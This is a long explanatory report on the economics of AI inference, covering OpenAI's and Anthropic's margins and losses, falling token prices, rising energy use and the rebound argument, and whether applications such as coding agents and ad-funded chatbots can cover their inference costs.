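This explains most of the apparent contradiction in reports about OpenAI. One report put its "compute margin" at around 70% in October 2025, while another gave an adjusted gross margin of 33% for all of 2025, down from 40% in 2024. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) collected the figures needed to reconcile the two margins in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for Epoch AI. OpenAI had revenue of about $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users.

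| OpenAI, 2025 | Costs subtracted | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying users | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| All inference | $8.8 billion | 33% |
| All inference, research and development | $23.8 billion | −82% |

The 66% is an average for the year, so a rising margin could have reached 70% in October. Sevilla and colleagues derived the $8.8 billion from the 33% margin, so it isn't independent evidence for that margin, but a separate report that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference does support it. The $15 billion for research and development is their own estimate.

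The 40% margin for 2024 is based on revenue of $4 billion and inference and hosting costs of $2.4 billion, which include the cost of serving free users. If free use grows faster than paid use, the overall margin can fall even while the margin on paying users rises.

Companies can also record the cost of inference for free users as a marketing expense, which leaves it out of the gross margin calculation. Sevilla and colleagues suspect this happened in some reports about OpenAI. OpenAI's reported sales and marketing spending rose from $300 million in 2024 to $2 billion in the first half of 2025.

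Advertising could turn free users into a source of income. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI's advertising was on track as of August to bring in $1 billion a year. That is about a quarter of what the company spent on inference for free users in 2025.

### What Anthropic's 85% margin measures

The best evidence on a leading developer comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26. Revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, compares revenue with spending on computing and infrastructure, including training. In early 2025, Anthropic brought in about $0.40 of revenue for each dollar of this spending. In the June quarter of 2026, it brought in $2.08 and had an operating income of $974 million, or 8% of revenue.

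Two days later, the news site The Information published Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The 85% matches the prospectus's revenue of $16.28 billion and "cost of revenue" of $2.4 billion (1 − 2.4 / 16.28 = 85%). Kahn describes the cost of revenue as the cost of the tokens served to customers, so the margin excludes training. SemiAnalysis calls it the inference gross margin, and gives a separate "compute margin" of 41% that also subtracts the cost of computing for training and research.

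Kahn writes that Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, but that figure is probably the total for all computing, including the $2.4 billion. If the total were $12.1 billion, subtracting the second-quarter bill of $5.6 billion would leave $6.5 billion for the first quarter, more than that quarter's revenue of $4.7 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that revenue already exceeded computing costs in the first quarter. A total of $9.7 billion also matches SemiAnalysis' compute margin almost exactly.

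On that reading, the half-year looks like this:

| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Billion dollars | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 100% |
| Cost of revenue | 2.4 | 85% |
| Computing for training and research | about 7.3 | 40% |
| All other costs, including staff | about 7.3 | −4% |

The last row follows from the operating loss of $693 million that Parekh reports for the half-year. Anthropic's much larger net loss of $80.7 billion comes almost entirely from non-cash accounting changes in the value of convertible notes. Tully also cites an "adjusted" operating income of $1.6 billion, which leaves out employees' share awards and some other expenses.

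The 85% margin is also calculated before subtracting the cut that cloud companies take when they sell Anthropic's models (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*). Lorica reports that 48% of first-half revenue came through these companies' marketplaces. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a marketplace that keeps $20, and serving costs $15. If Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and counts the $20 as a selling expense, its gross margin is 85%. A company that records only its $80 share as revenue has a gross margin of 81%, even though both keep $65.

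Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). This difference affects comparisons of the two companies' revenue.

An independent check suggests that a serving margin of 85% is plausible. SemiAnalysis staff say that each megawatt used for inference now earns Anthropic over $60 million, presumably per year, up from about $16 million last year. That is about $6,850 per megawatt-hour. Running H100s costs a large owner about $1,083 per megawatt-hour, or $2,537 at market rents. The margin would be 84% at the owner's cost and 63% at market rents. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic uses several types of chip and pays its suppliers a profit.

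Before the filing, the investment-data company PitchBook (2026) used data on Anthropic's computing to estimate a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. The filing's figures for that quarter give a compute margin of 52%. PitchBook's estimate was much closer to this margin, which counts training, than to the 85% that later made headlines.

### The third quarter at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's profit lasted one quarter. In the three months to September, revenue rose to $16.95 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), but it had an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. The loss is evidence about the cost of inference if the company needed this capacity to serve customers, but if it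 used the capacity for training, the serving margin may not have changed.

OpenAI's loss was far larger. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing investor documents seen by The Wall Street Journal, reports quarterly revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion in share awards. Counting those awards, OpenAI spent about $23.5 billion in the quarter, a third more than Anthropic, while its revenue was about 40% lower. Part of the revenue gap exists because the two companies account for cloud sales differently.

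OpenAI's adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109% between the second and third quarters. Its costs still rose more than its revenue, by about $4.1 billion compared with about $3.3 billion. These costs include training, so the increase doesn't mean that OpenAI lost money serving its new customers.

### Hosts of open models and resellers

A company that hosts open models pays nothing to train them, but any competitor can download the same weights and offer them for less. The company's margin therefore depends mainly on hardware costs and on how busy it keeps its machines.

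A host that rented an H200 and charged DigitalOcean's price for Llama 3.3 70B would break even at about 36% of capacity, as calculated earlier from Baranwal's tests. At full capacity, its gross margin would be 64%. If competition halved the price, the host would need to run the GPU at 72% of capacity to cover the rent.

Resellers are in a harder position because they pay another company's price for inference. Cursor, a coding tool, sold subscriptions while buying much of its inference from developers such as Anthropic. It reportedly had a gross margin of −23% in the quarter to January 2026, meaning it spent $1.23 on direct costs for each dollar of revenue.

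If a reseller with this margin spends the entire $1.23 on tokens from a developer with an 85% serving margin, the developer's cost is about 18 cents and its profit is $1.05. The reseller loses 23 cents, even though the customer pays more than five times the cost of the computing.

Resellers also compete with their own suppliers, the model developers. If a developer's subscription includes more use than the same money would buy at per-token prices, a reseller that pays those prices can't match it without losing money. The reseller can charge customers by use, send more requests to cheaper models or train its own model, which would add training costs.

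### How a short lifetime can undo a positive margin

A model with a good serving margin can still lose money if a better one replaces it too soon. Sevilla and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August 7 to December 11, 2025. Since OpenAI doesn't publish results for individual models, they counted all its products during those four months.

| OpenAI during GPT-5's four months | Billion dollars |
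|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Inference for paying and free users | 4 |
| Staff, excluding research | 1 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 |

The gross margin comes to about 30%, with a range of 25–45%. After the other costs in the table, OpenAI roughly broke even. This excludes the share of revenue it owed Microsoft, reportedly about 20%.

The gross profit of $2 billion, or $0.5 billion a month, excludes research and development. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the R&D spending in the four months before GPT-5's release, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion. GPT-5 would have needed ten months to recover that spending at the same rate of profit, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

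Even at the 66% margin for paying users alone, $6 billion of revenue would leave about $4 billion, less than the cost of development. At Anthropic's 85% margin, it would leave $5.1 billion, just enough to cover that cost.

The choice of development costs is harder to defend. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that research costs can't be cleanly assigned to one model. Some of the $5 billion paid for work that later models also used, which makes GPT-5 look less profitable than it was. On the other hand, GPT-5 benefited from research done before those four months, and older models earned part of the revenue.

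### Is training an investment or a running cost?

Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have argued that each model earns back its development cost, and that companies report losses because they are already paying for a larger successor. Suppose, for example, that each model earns twice its training cost in gross profit the year after it is trained, and that each successor costs five times as much to train.

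| Year | Gross profit from last year's model | Training of the next model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $5 billion | −$3 billion |
| 3 | $10 billion | $25 billion | −$15 billion |
| 4, if training costs stop growing | $50 billion | $25 billion | +$25 billion |

In this example, every model brings in twice the money spent on it, but the company's losses grow until year 4. The company loses money in any year when it spends more than twice as much on training as it did the year before. Investors who expect the growth in training costs to slow can reasonably treat the early losses as an investment.

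Anthropic's June quarter supports this view more strongly than a calculation for a single model could. Its revenue covered the training of future models, which probably cost more to train than the models earning that revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so growth had used little of its investors' money.

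The opposing view is that a company can't stop training without losing its customers. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If most income comes from models that new, training is more like a recurring operating expense than a one-time investment. Lorica argues that cutting research could raise margins for a while but give competitors an opening.

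Customers can switch quickly. In May, Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work of hundreds of engineers at the software company Rippling, and OpenAI's did 16%. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reports that the positions have since reversed as OpenAI undercut Anthropic on price. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also mentions aggressive price cuts among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery.

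Lower prices would reduce the compute margin much more than the inference gross margin. If Anthropic had sold the same number of tokens at half the price in the first half of 2026, its inference gross margin would have fallen from 85% to about 70%, which is still high. Its compute margin, which counts all computing costs, would have fallen from 40% to −19%. The lower price might attract more customers, but serving them would take more machines.

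However, the revenue share of new models may overstate the need for training. Many customers move to the newest model because it is available, and would have kept paying for the old one if no developer had released anything better. Training is therefore a running cost for a company whose rivals keep training, but the industry as a whole could spend less without losing all those customers. A developer's profit depends partly on how much its competitors spend on training.

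### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic has also committed to much of its future spending on computing. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts in the October filing, and 70% of that, $441 billion, can't be cancelled. Kahn's figure is up to $750 billion, including chip leases, and Rijo reports $895.4 billion from the amended November filing.

At the end of June, customer contracts guaranteed Anthropic about $10.8 billion in future revenue, a fortieth of the commitments it can't cancel. Kahn reports that about 80% of the company's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and that many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

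The SemiAnalysis staff are less worried. They say Anthropic can leave some contracts at about 90 days' notice and would have over $200 billion in cash after selling its shares. The commitments also let Anthropic choose how to use the machines, so it can move capacity from training to serving if demand grows faster than expected. But a high serving margin won't help much if demand falls, because the company will pay for the machines whether or not they generate tokens.

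### What the accounts can decide

Published accounts show that Anthropic's customers pay more than the direct cost of serving them. Even if its serving costs had been twice as high, its gross margin would have been about 70%. Leaked figures for OpenAI, which are weaker evidence, also show a positive margin in 2025, whether or not free users are counted.

Accounts also show whether a company can pay all its bills from revenue in a given period. Anthropic is close to doing so, but OpenAI is far from it.

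They don't show how long a model would keep earning money if its developer stopped training new ones, because neither company has stopped. Revenue broken down by model age would help, especially from a developer that had fallen behind its rivals. So would accounts that spread each model's cost over the months in which it earns money. At the same serving margin, a model used for two years can support a much larger training budget than one used for six months.

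Anthropic went public in November, so investors will be able to follow its ratio of revenue to computing costs. In the June quarter, its costs other than computing were about $5 billion. With revenue and those other costs unchanged, it would have broken even at about $1.75 of revenue per dollar spent on computing.

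## Why do total spending and power use rise while tokens get cheaper?

Total spending and power use rise because people use many more tokens each year, and more of those tokens come from large models with long contexts. The price of reaching a fixed test score has recently fallen about five- to tenfold a year, but the world's token use has grown about tenfold. Data centres built for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

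"AI is getting cheaper" can refer to the price of a fixed level of ability, of a token from the best model, or of a finished task. Only the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen steadily.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

In 2025, Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls. For each record score on six benchmarks, it listed the models that later matched or beat that score at a lower price than any earlier model, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their prices over time. Each price is an average of input and output token prices, with input weighted three times as heavily.

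The table shows the steps for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 0.12 |

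The line fitted to the prices falls 40-fold a year, but the first and last prices alone give a fall of about 27-fold a year. Most of the decline happened in less than three months of 2024, so the annual rate is a rough summary of a few large drops.

Across all benchmarks and scores, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold rate seems to come from only four prices over seven months for matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions. The price fell 62-fold in that time, and the annual rate is that decline extrapolated to a full year. Epoch AI doubted that the fastest declines would last. It also warned that developers may have trained some models on benchmark questions, which would make a cheap model look more capable than it is.

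Epoch AI left out reasoning models, because a low price per token means little if a model writes many more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, with price data from April 2024 to October 2025, and fitted this equation:

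log(cost of the benchmark) = constant + a × log(score / (1 − score)) + b × time

The coefficient b gives the yearly change in cost for models with the same score. The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. Costs for these models fell five- to tenfold a year on science and mathematics questions. The average decline on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, was similar, but the estimate uses 21 data points and is consistent with no decline.

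Costs fell much faster at higher levels of ability, by 31-fold a year for the highest group of science scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. Tasks that models have only recently become able to do therefore get cheaper faster than tasks that small models could already do.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall in prices came from better models and software. They looked only at open models, whose hosts compete on price, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about threefold a year. Some of that could still come from shrinking profit margins, because hosts can cut prices without becoming more efficient.

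Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020, or roughly threefold a year. Prices fell more slowly within tiers, halving every 1.10 years for economy models (1.9-fold a year) and every 1.55 years for mid-range models (1.6-fold a year). This is probably because a price tier keeps its place in the market while the models in it improve.

The number of tokens needed for a given result can fall too. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI data, o4-mini generated 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million. That is a factor of 8.6 fewer tokens, so if each one cost three times as much, the total cost would still fall by a factor of 2.9.

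### The price of a token from the best model

The best model's tokens can get more expensive. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $15 for GPT-4o in May 2024. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, cost $30, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). In late November, the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic cost up to $40, presumably also for output. That is a third less than GPT-4's price but 2.7 times GPT-4o's.

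A new top model can be much larger than the one it replaces, so its tokens can cost more to produce even on better hardware. GPT-5.5 sold for $30 per million output tokens when the open model Kimi K2.6 sold for $4. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half of its price as gross margin, while Kimi's developer sells at close to cost. If so, a GPT-5.5 token costs about four times as much to produce as a Kimi K2.6 token.

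### The price of a finished task

The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens, and tasks now use far more tokens. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, attributes rising costs to larger models, reasoning tokens, and agents that take 20 to 100 turns per task.

A 500-token answer from GPT-4 cost 3 cents in 2023, not counting the input. At DeepSeek R1's early 2025 prices, the median coding request in SemiAnalysis' recordings would cost 2.1 cents, so a task with 20 to 100 such requests would cost between $0.42 and $2.10. That task would cost 14 to 70 times as much as the GPT-4 answer even though the output price per token is 27 times lower, but the customer would also get far more work for the money.

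The cost of benchmarking a typical new model also stayed flat or rose in the data that Gundlach and colleagues collected, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models cost thousands of dollars.

### Splitting up the growth

The electricity used for inference is the product of four numbers:

total energy = users × requests per user × tokens per request × energy per token

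Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service triples its users, each user sends twice as many requests, and each request uses five times as many tokens. The service then handles 30 times as many tokens. If energy per token falls to a tenth, total energy still triples.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 300 million | × 3 |
| Requests per user per day | 5 | 10 | × 2 |
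| Tokens per request | 400 | 2,000 | × 5 |
| Joules per token | 2 | 0.2 | ÷ 10 |
| Energy per day | 111 MWh | 333 MWh | × 3 |
| Average power | 4.6 MW | 13.9 MW | × 3 |

If the price per token also falls tenfold, customers' total spending triples as well.

No one publishes all four numbers for a real service, but some rough figures exist for the industry. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from spring 2026, the number of people using large providers' models tripled within a year and the providers' revenue grew fivefold. Epoch AI cites about tenfold annual growth in tokens at Google and a similar estimate for all providers from the newsletter Exponential View. Combining these figures gives the other rows of the table.

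| Change over about a year | Factor |
|---|---|
| Active users | 3 |
| Tokens processed | 10 |
| Tokens per user | 3.3 |
| Revenue | 5 |
| Revenue per token | 0.5 |
| Electricity of AI-focused data centres | 1.5 |
| Electricity per token | 0.15 |

The calculated rows are only rough estimates, because the figures cover different companies and slightly different periods, and the data centres also train models. Token counts can exaggerate the growth in work, because much of an agent's input is cached text that it resends with every call.

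People can use far more tokens at work than in ordinary chat. Meta's 85,000 employees reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23 million per person per day, counting input and output. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens.

### A billion queries a day

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day need 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or about 30 megawatts of continuous power. If 10% of the queries are long reasoning ones, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, or 71 megawatts. Efficiency gains of 1.5 to 3 times would lower it to 0.8 gigawatt-hours.

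In the mixed case, the 900 million ordinary queries use about 0.66 gigawatt-hours and the 100 million long ones use about 1 gigawatt-hour, so a tenth of the queries use about 60% of the electricity. The efficiency gains roughly cancel the growth only because the share of long queries stays at 10%. At 30%, the more efficient fleet would again need about 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

Oviedo and colleagues chose 10% so that long queries would account for roughly half of all tokens, in line with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Their calculation leaves out very long inputs and the tools that agents use. Agents could change the result considerably, since at Bahi's estimate of 150 watt-hours per delegated coding task, 5 million tasks a day would use as much electricity as a billion ordinary queries.

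Ordinary chat, by contrast, would still use little electricity even at the scale of web search. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that 10 billion short queries a day would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours a year on a more efficient fleet. That is 0.25% of what the world's data centres used in 2025.

### Can capacity keep up with demand?

According to the November estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Power use grows more slowly than capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. At OpenAI, for example, data-centre power tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, while computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI.

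In May, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's hardware could produce. It assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 GPUs, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, ran Kimi K2.6, and adjusted its theoretical model to match InferenceX measurements. The result depends heavily on context length:

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
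| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Exponential View estimates current use at about 5 billion tokens per second, most of them probably input. The GPUs could handle that easily with short or medium contexts. But if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of context, the GPUs would fall short over most of that range.

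If demand at current prices keeps growing tenfold a year and capacity grows 4.6-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity more than doubles each year. Providers would have to raise prices, tighten usage limits or move customers to smaller models. Epoch AI expects tokens from the largest models to become more expensive, while ordinary users switch to small models that soon match today's best. The price of a fixed level of ability could therefore keep falling during a shortage. The forecast is uncertain because no one knows the size of the models that produce today's tokens.

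Spending on hardware has grown accordingly. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects this to rise another 75% in 2026, to over $700 billion (*Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing bill is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

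### Data centres' share of the world's electricity

The IEA puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before. This covers all data-centre work, including web hosting and storage. The total was 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours that the world consumed, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). AI chips accounted for a minority of data centres' use. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold so far needed over 10 gigawatts, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A constant draw of 10 gigawatts would use 88 terawatt-hours in a year, about 18% of the data-centre total.

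The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity, and AI-focused data centres to triple their use. In November it repeated its warning that data centres' energy demand could double, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

This forecast assumes that growth slows, since tripling in five years means about 25% a year for AI-focused data centres, half the rate of 2025. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes the near-term limit to bottlenecks in energy and technology supply, including gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips. The IEA says growth could speed up after 2030 if suppliers clear these bottlenecks and energy-intensive uses keep spreading.

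### Does inference take 80–90% of AI's energy?

The common claim that inference accounts for 80–90% of AI's energy use comes from two company estimates made in 2019, neither of which measured energy. Nvidia estimated that inference made up 80–90% of machine-learning work, and Amazon's cloud division put it at 90% of machine-learning demand in the cloud. Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, repeated both figures in a 2021 paper on the carbon emissions of training, and later writers presented them as a share of energy use. Both companies were selling chips for inference, and their estimates predate ChatGPT.

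Measurements and accounts from individual companies give lower shares:

- Google's records for 2019 to 2021 put inference at about 60% of its machine-learning energy.
- Meta reported in 2022 that inference took up about 70% of the power capacity of its AI systems.
- Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI.
- In 2025, OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference and $15 billion on research and development. Inference was therefore at least 37% of its computing costs, since the $15 billion also includes staff.
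- In the first half of 2026, serving customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's computing costs. Inference for free users may come on top.

Spending is an imperfect substitute for energy, but the two should be fairly close within a company that uses similar machines for both jobs.

A single model rarely stays in use long enough for inference to reach 80% of the energy used for training and inference combined. Epoch AI estimates that training a model like GPT-4o takes about 49 gigawatt-hours. At 0.34 watt-hours per query and a billion queries a day, inference would take 19 months to use four times as much, and longer if the experiments before the training run were counted. GPT-5 and its update, GPT-5.1, together served as OpenAI's main model for about four months.

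An inference share of 80–90% is plausible for a company that mainly serves finished models, and a host that trains nothing is at 100%, but the figure is wrong for the leading developers. The worldwide share is unknown. It may be higher than the leading developers' share, because they use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The share also depends on whether inference done during training counts. Developers train reasoning models partly by having them write large numbers of answers, which is technically inference but serves no customer.

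### The rebound argument

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. The same could happen with AI. Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge this "rebound effect" but do not estimate its size.

Whether total consumption rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If the price falls by a factor of g, use rises by a factor of g^ε. When energy per token and price both fall by g:

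total energy after / total energy before = g^ε / g = g^(ε − 1)

Total energy therefore rises only if ε is greater than 1. Spending follows the same formula. For a tenfold improvement:

| Elasticity | Use | Total energy and spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | × 0.32 |
| 1 | × 10 | unchanged |
| 1.5 | × 32 | × 3.2 |

In the earlier example, the price fell tenfold and token use rose thirtyfold. If the lower price had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 1.5.

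The price per token can fall by less than the energy per token. If a g-fold energy saving lowers the price by a factor of g^θ, total energy rises only if θ × ε is greater than 1, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Electricity is only about 7% of a large owner's cost, so a method that halves the electricity used per token and changes nothing else would cut the price by at most 3.5%. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, use would grow by about 5% and total energy would fall by 47%. Larger batches and better models also produce more tokens per hour from the same hardware, so they can lower the price by the same factor as the energy.

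The main evidence for a strong rebound is that revenue and electricity use have both risen while efficiency improved. Epoch AI notes that lower costs make additional uses worthwhile. Demand for agents is probably more sensitive to price than demand for chat, because a person can read only so many answers, while a company can run as many agents as it can afford.

But we can't calculate the price elasticity of demand from these trends alone, because better models and new habits also increase use. If we attribute a tenfold growth in tokens entirely to the five- to tenfold fall in the price of a fixed level of ability, the elasticity is between 1.0 and 1.4. If we use the halving of revenue per token instead, it is 3.3. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month, much faster than any price has fallen. Switching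 to a cheaper provider is also weak evidence of how total demand responds to price, because it moves use from one company to another.

Past forecasts give some reason to doubt that demand will grow faster than efficiency improves. Oviedo and colleagues cite a 1999 prediction that the internet would use half of America's electricity by 2010, when data centres actually used about 2%. A 2015 forecast put data centres' electricity use in 2030 at 8,000 terawatt-hours, more than eight times what the IEA now expects. Forecasters have underestimated efficiency before, but these examples don't show how demand for AI will respond to lower prices.

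While hardware and grid connections are scarce, the elasticity of demand matters less for total power use. An operator with customers waiting will use any power it saves to run more accelerators, so efficiency gains produce more tokens and leave the site's consumption about the same. How fast companies can build and connect data centres then determines total power use. Elasticity will matter more once supply catches up, because it will determine whether cheaper tokens attract enough new work to justify building more data centres.

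## Which applications can pay for their inference?

An application can pay for its inference if a finished task is worth more than the total cost of the tokens, failed attempts and human checking behind it. Coding agents can do this even with large token bills, because engineers' time is expensive. Free chatbots and continuous video analysis earn so little per answer or frame that a fraction of a cent in extra cost can turn a profit into a loss.

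### The test

An application covers its costs if

value of a completed task > (cost per attempt / success rate) + cost of human checking

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first term on the right, the average cost of getting one correct answer. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average, so at 10 cents per attempt a correct answer costs 40 cents. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. The formula treats attempts as independent, but a model that misreads a task will often misread it again, so retries can cost more than the formula predicts.

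The cost per completed task includes human checking. If someone has to check failed attempts as well as successful ones, the cost of checking each attempt also has to be divided by the success rate.

Erol and colleagues compared ten models on six sets of problems, assuming that a customer could hire a human expert whenever that was cheaper. For adding two-digit numbers, a correct answer cost $0.00005 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and $0.019 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, about 400 times as much. On AIME mathematics problems, the average cost was $15.33 with the small model, which presumably left most of the work to the expert, and $2.85 with o1. The model with the lowest price per token can therefore have the lowest or the highest cost per correct answer, depending on the task.

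### A cheap model that often fails

Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note for PitchBook, added the cost of human time to this calculation. In the example, an agent reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000 per attempt. At July's list prices, that costs about 13 cents with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and 60 cents with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Rolfes assumes that Muse Spark succeeds 75% of the time and Opus 90%, and that each failure takes up $17 of someone's time, or about ten minutes:

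cost per completed task = (cost per attempt + $17 × (1 − success rate)) / success rate

The last row of the table shows what happens if a person spends those ten minutes on every attempt, successful or not.

| Cost per completed task | Muse Spark 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | $0.17 | $0.67 |
| Tokens and $17 per failure | $5.83 | $2.56 |
| Tokens and $17 per attempt | $22.83 | $19.56 |

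Muse Spark costs a quarter as much as the other model if failures cost nothing, but more than twice as much if each failure costs $17. The two cost the same when a failure costs $2.24. If every attempt needs checking, both cost around $20, so the choice between them matters much less.

The success rates are assumptions, and small changes to them can reverse the ranking. Muse Spark would cost the same per task as Opus at a success rate of 87.6%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $2.62 per task, slightly more than Opus, if it succeeds 88% of the time, but $2.18 if it also reaches 90%.

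If software can check the result, for example by running tests, the customer can try the cheap model first and send only its failures to the expensive one. In this example, that would cost about 29 cents per task, compared with 67 cents for Opus alone. However, Opus would probably do worse than usual on the tasks that Muse Spark failed.

### Chatbots funded by advertising

An advertisement sold at $25 per thousand views earns 2.5 cents per view. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining inference cost*, calculates what an answer costs at October's list prices, assuming a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. A provider's own cost may be lower than the list price.

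| Model | Cost per answer | Answers that one view pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.00045 | 56 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $0.009 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon with 10,000 reasoning tokens | $0.11 | 0.2 |

Advertising can easily pay for short answers from a small model, but it would take more than four ad views to pay for one answer with long reasoning.

OpenAI began showing ads to American users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans in February 2026. The price soon dropped from $60 to $25 per thousand views, according to *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026). The Keyword gives a range of $15 to $40, depending on the type of product.

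So far, the advertisements don't cover the cost of serving free users. Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze estimate in a working paper that each free user brings in about $1 a year in advertising revenue and costs about $5 in inference (described in Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). The revenue figure fits the $1 billion a year mentioned earlier, since OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports more than a billion weekly users.

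At $25 per thousand ad views, covering $1 per user per year takes only 40 views per user. Covering $5 takes 200, or about four a week. That seems achievable, since OpenAI was still introducing advertisements in many countries in August.

The price is less certain to hold. Kaiser and Schulze studied almost 1,900 online shops and found that a visit from a ChatGPT advertisement brought in $0.89 of sales in the US, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search advertisement. They estimate that a click is worth about $0.26 to an advertiser, but the largest publicly known account paid $1.72. In *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads*, Osmundson (2026) reports prices of $3 to $22 per click. If the price per view fell by the same proportion as a drop from $1.72 to $0.26 per click, a view would earn about 0.4 cents. That would still pay for eight Haiku answers, but not for one from Gemini 4 Argon.

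Showing more advertisements, or placing them inside the answers, could drive users away. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a chatbot company that can spend advertising revenue on better answers, but the advertisements make its service less useful. In the model, a moderate limit on advertising can be best for users, because a ban would remove the money that pays for free service. Cheaper computing can lead the company to offer better answers with fewer advertisements. The model assumes a monopoly, so competition could change these results.

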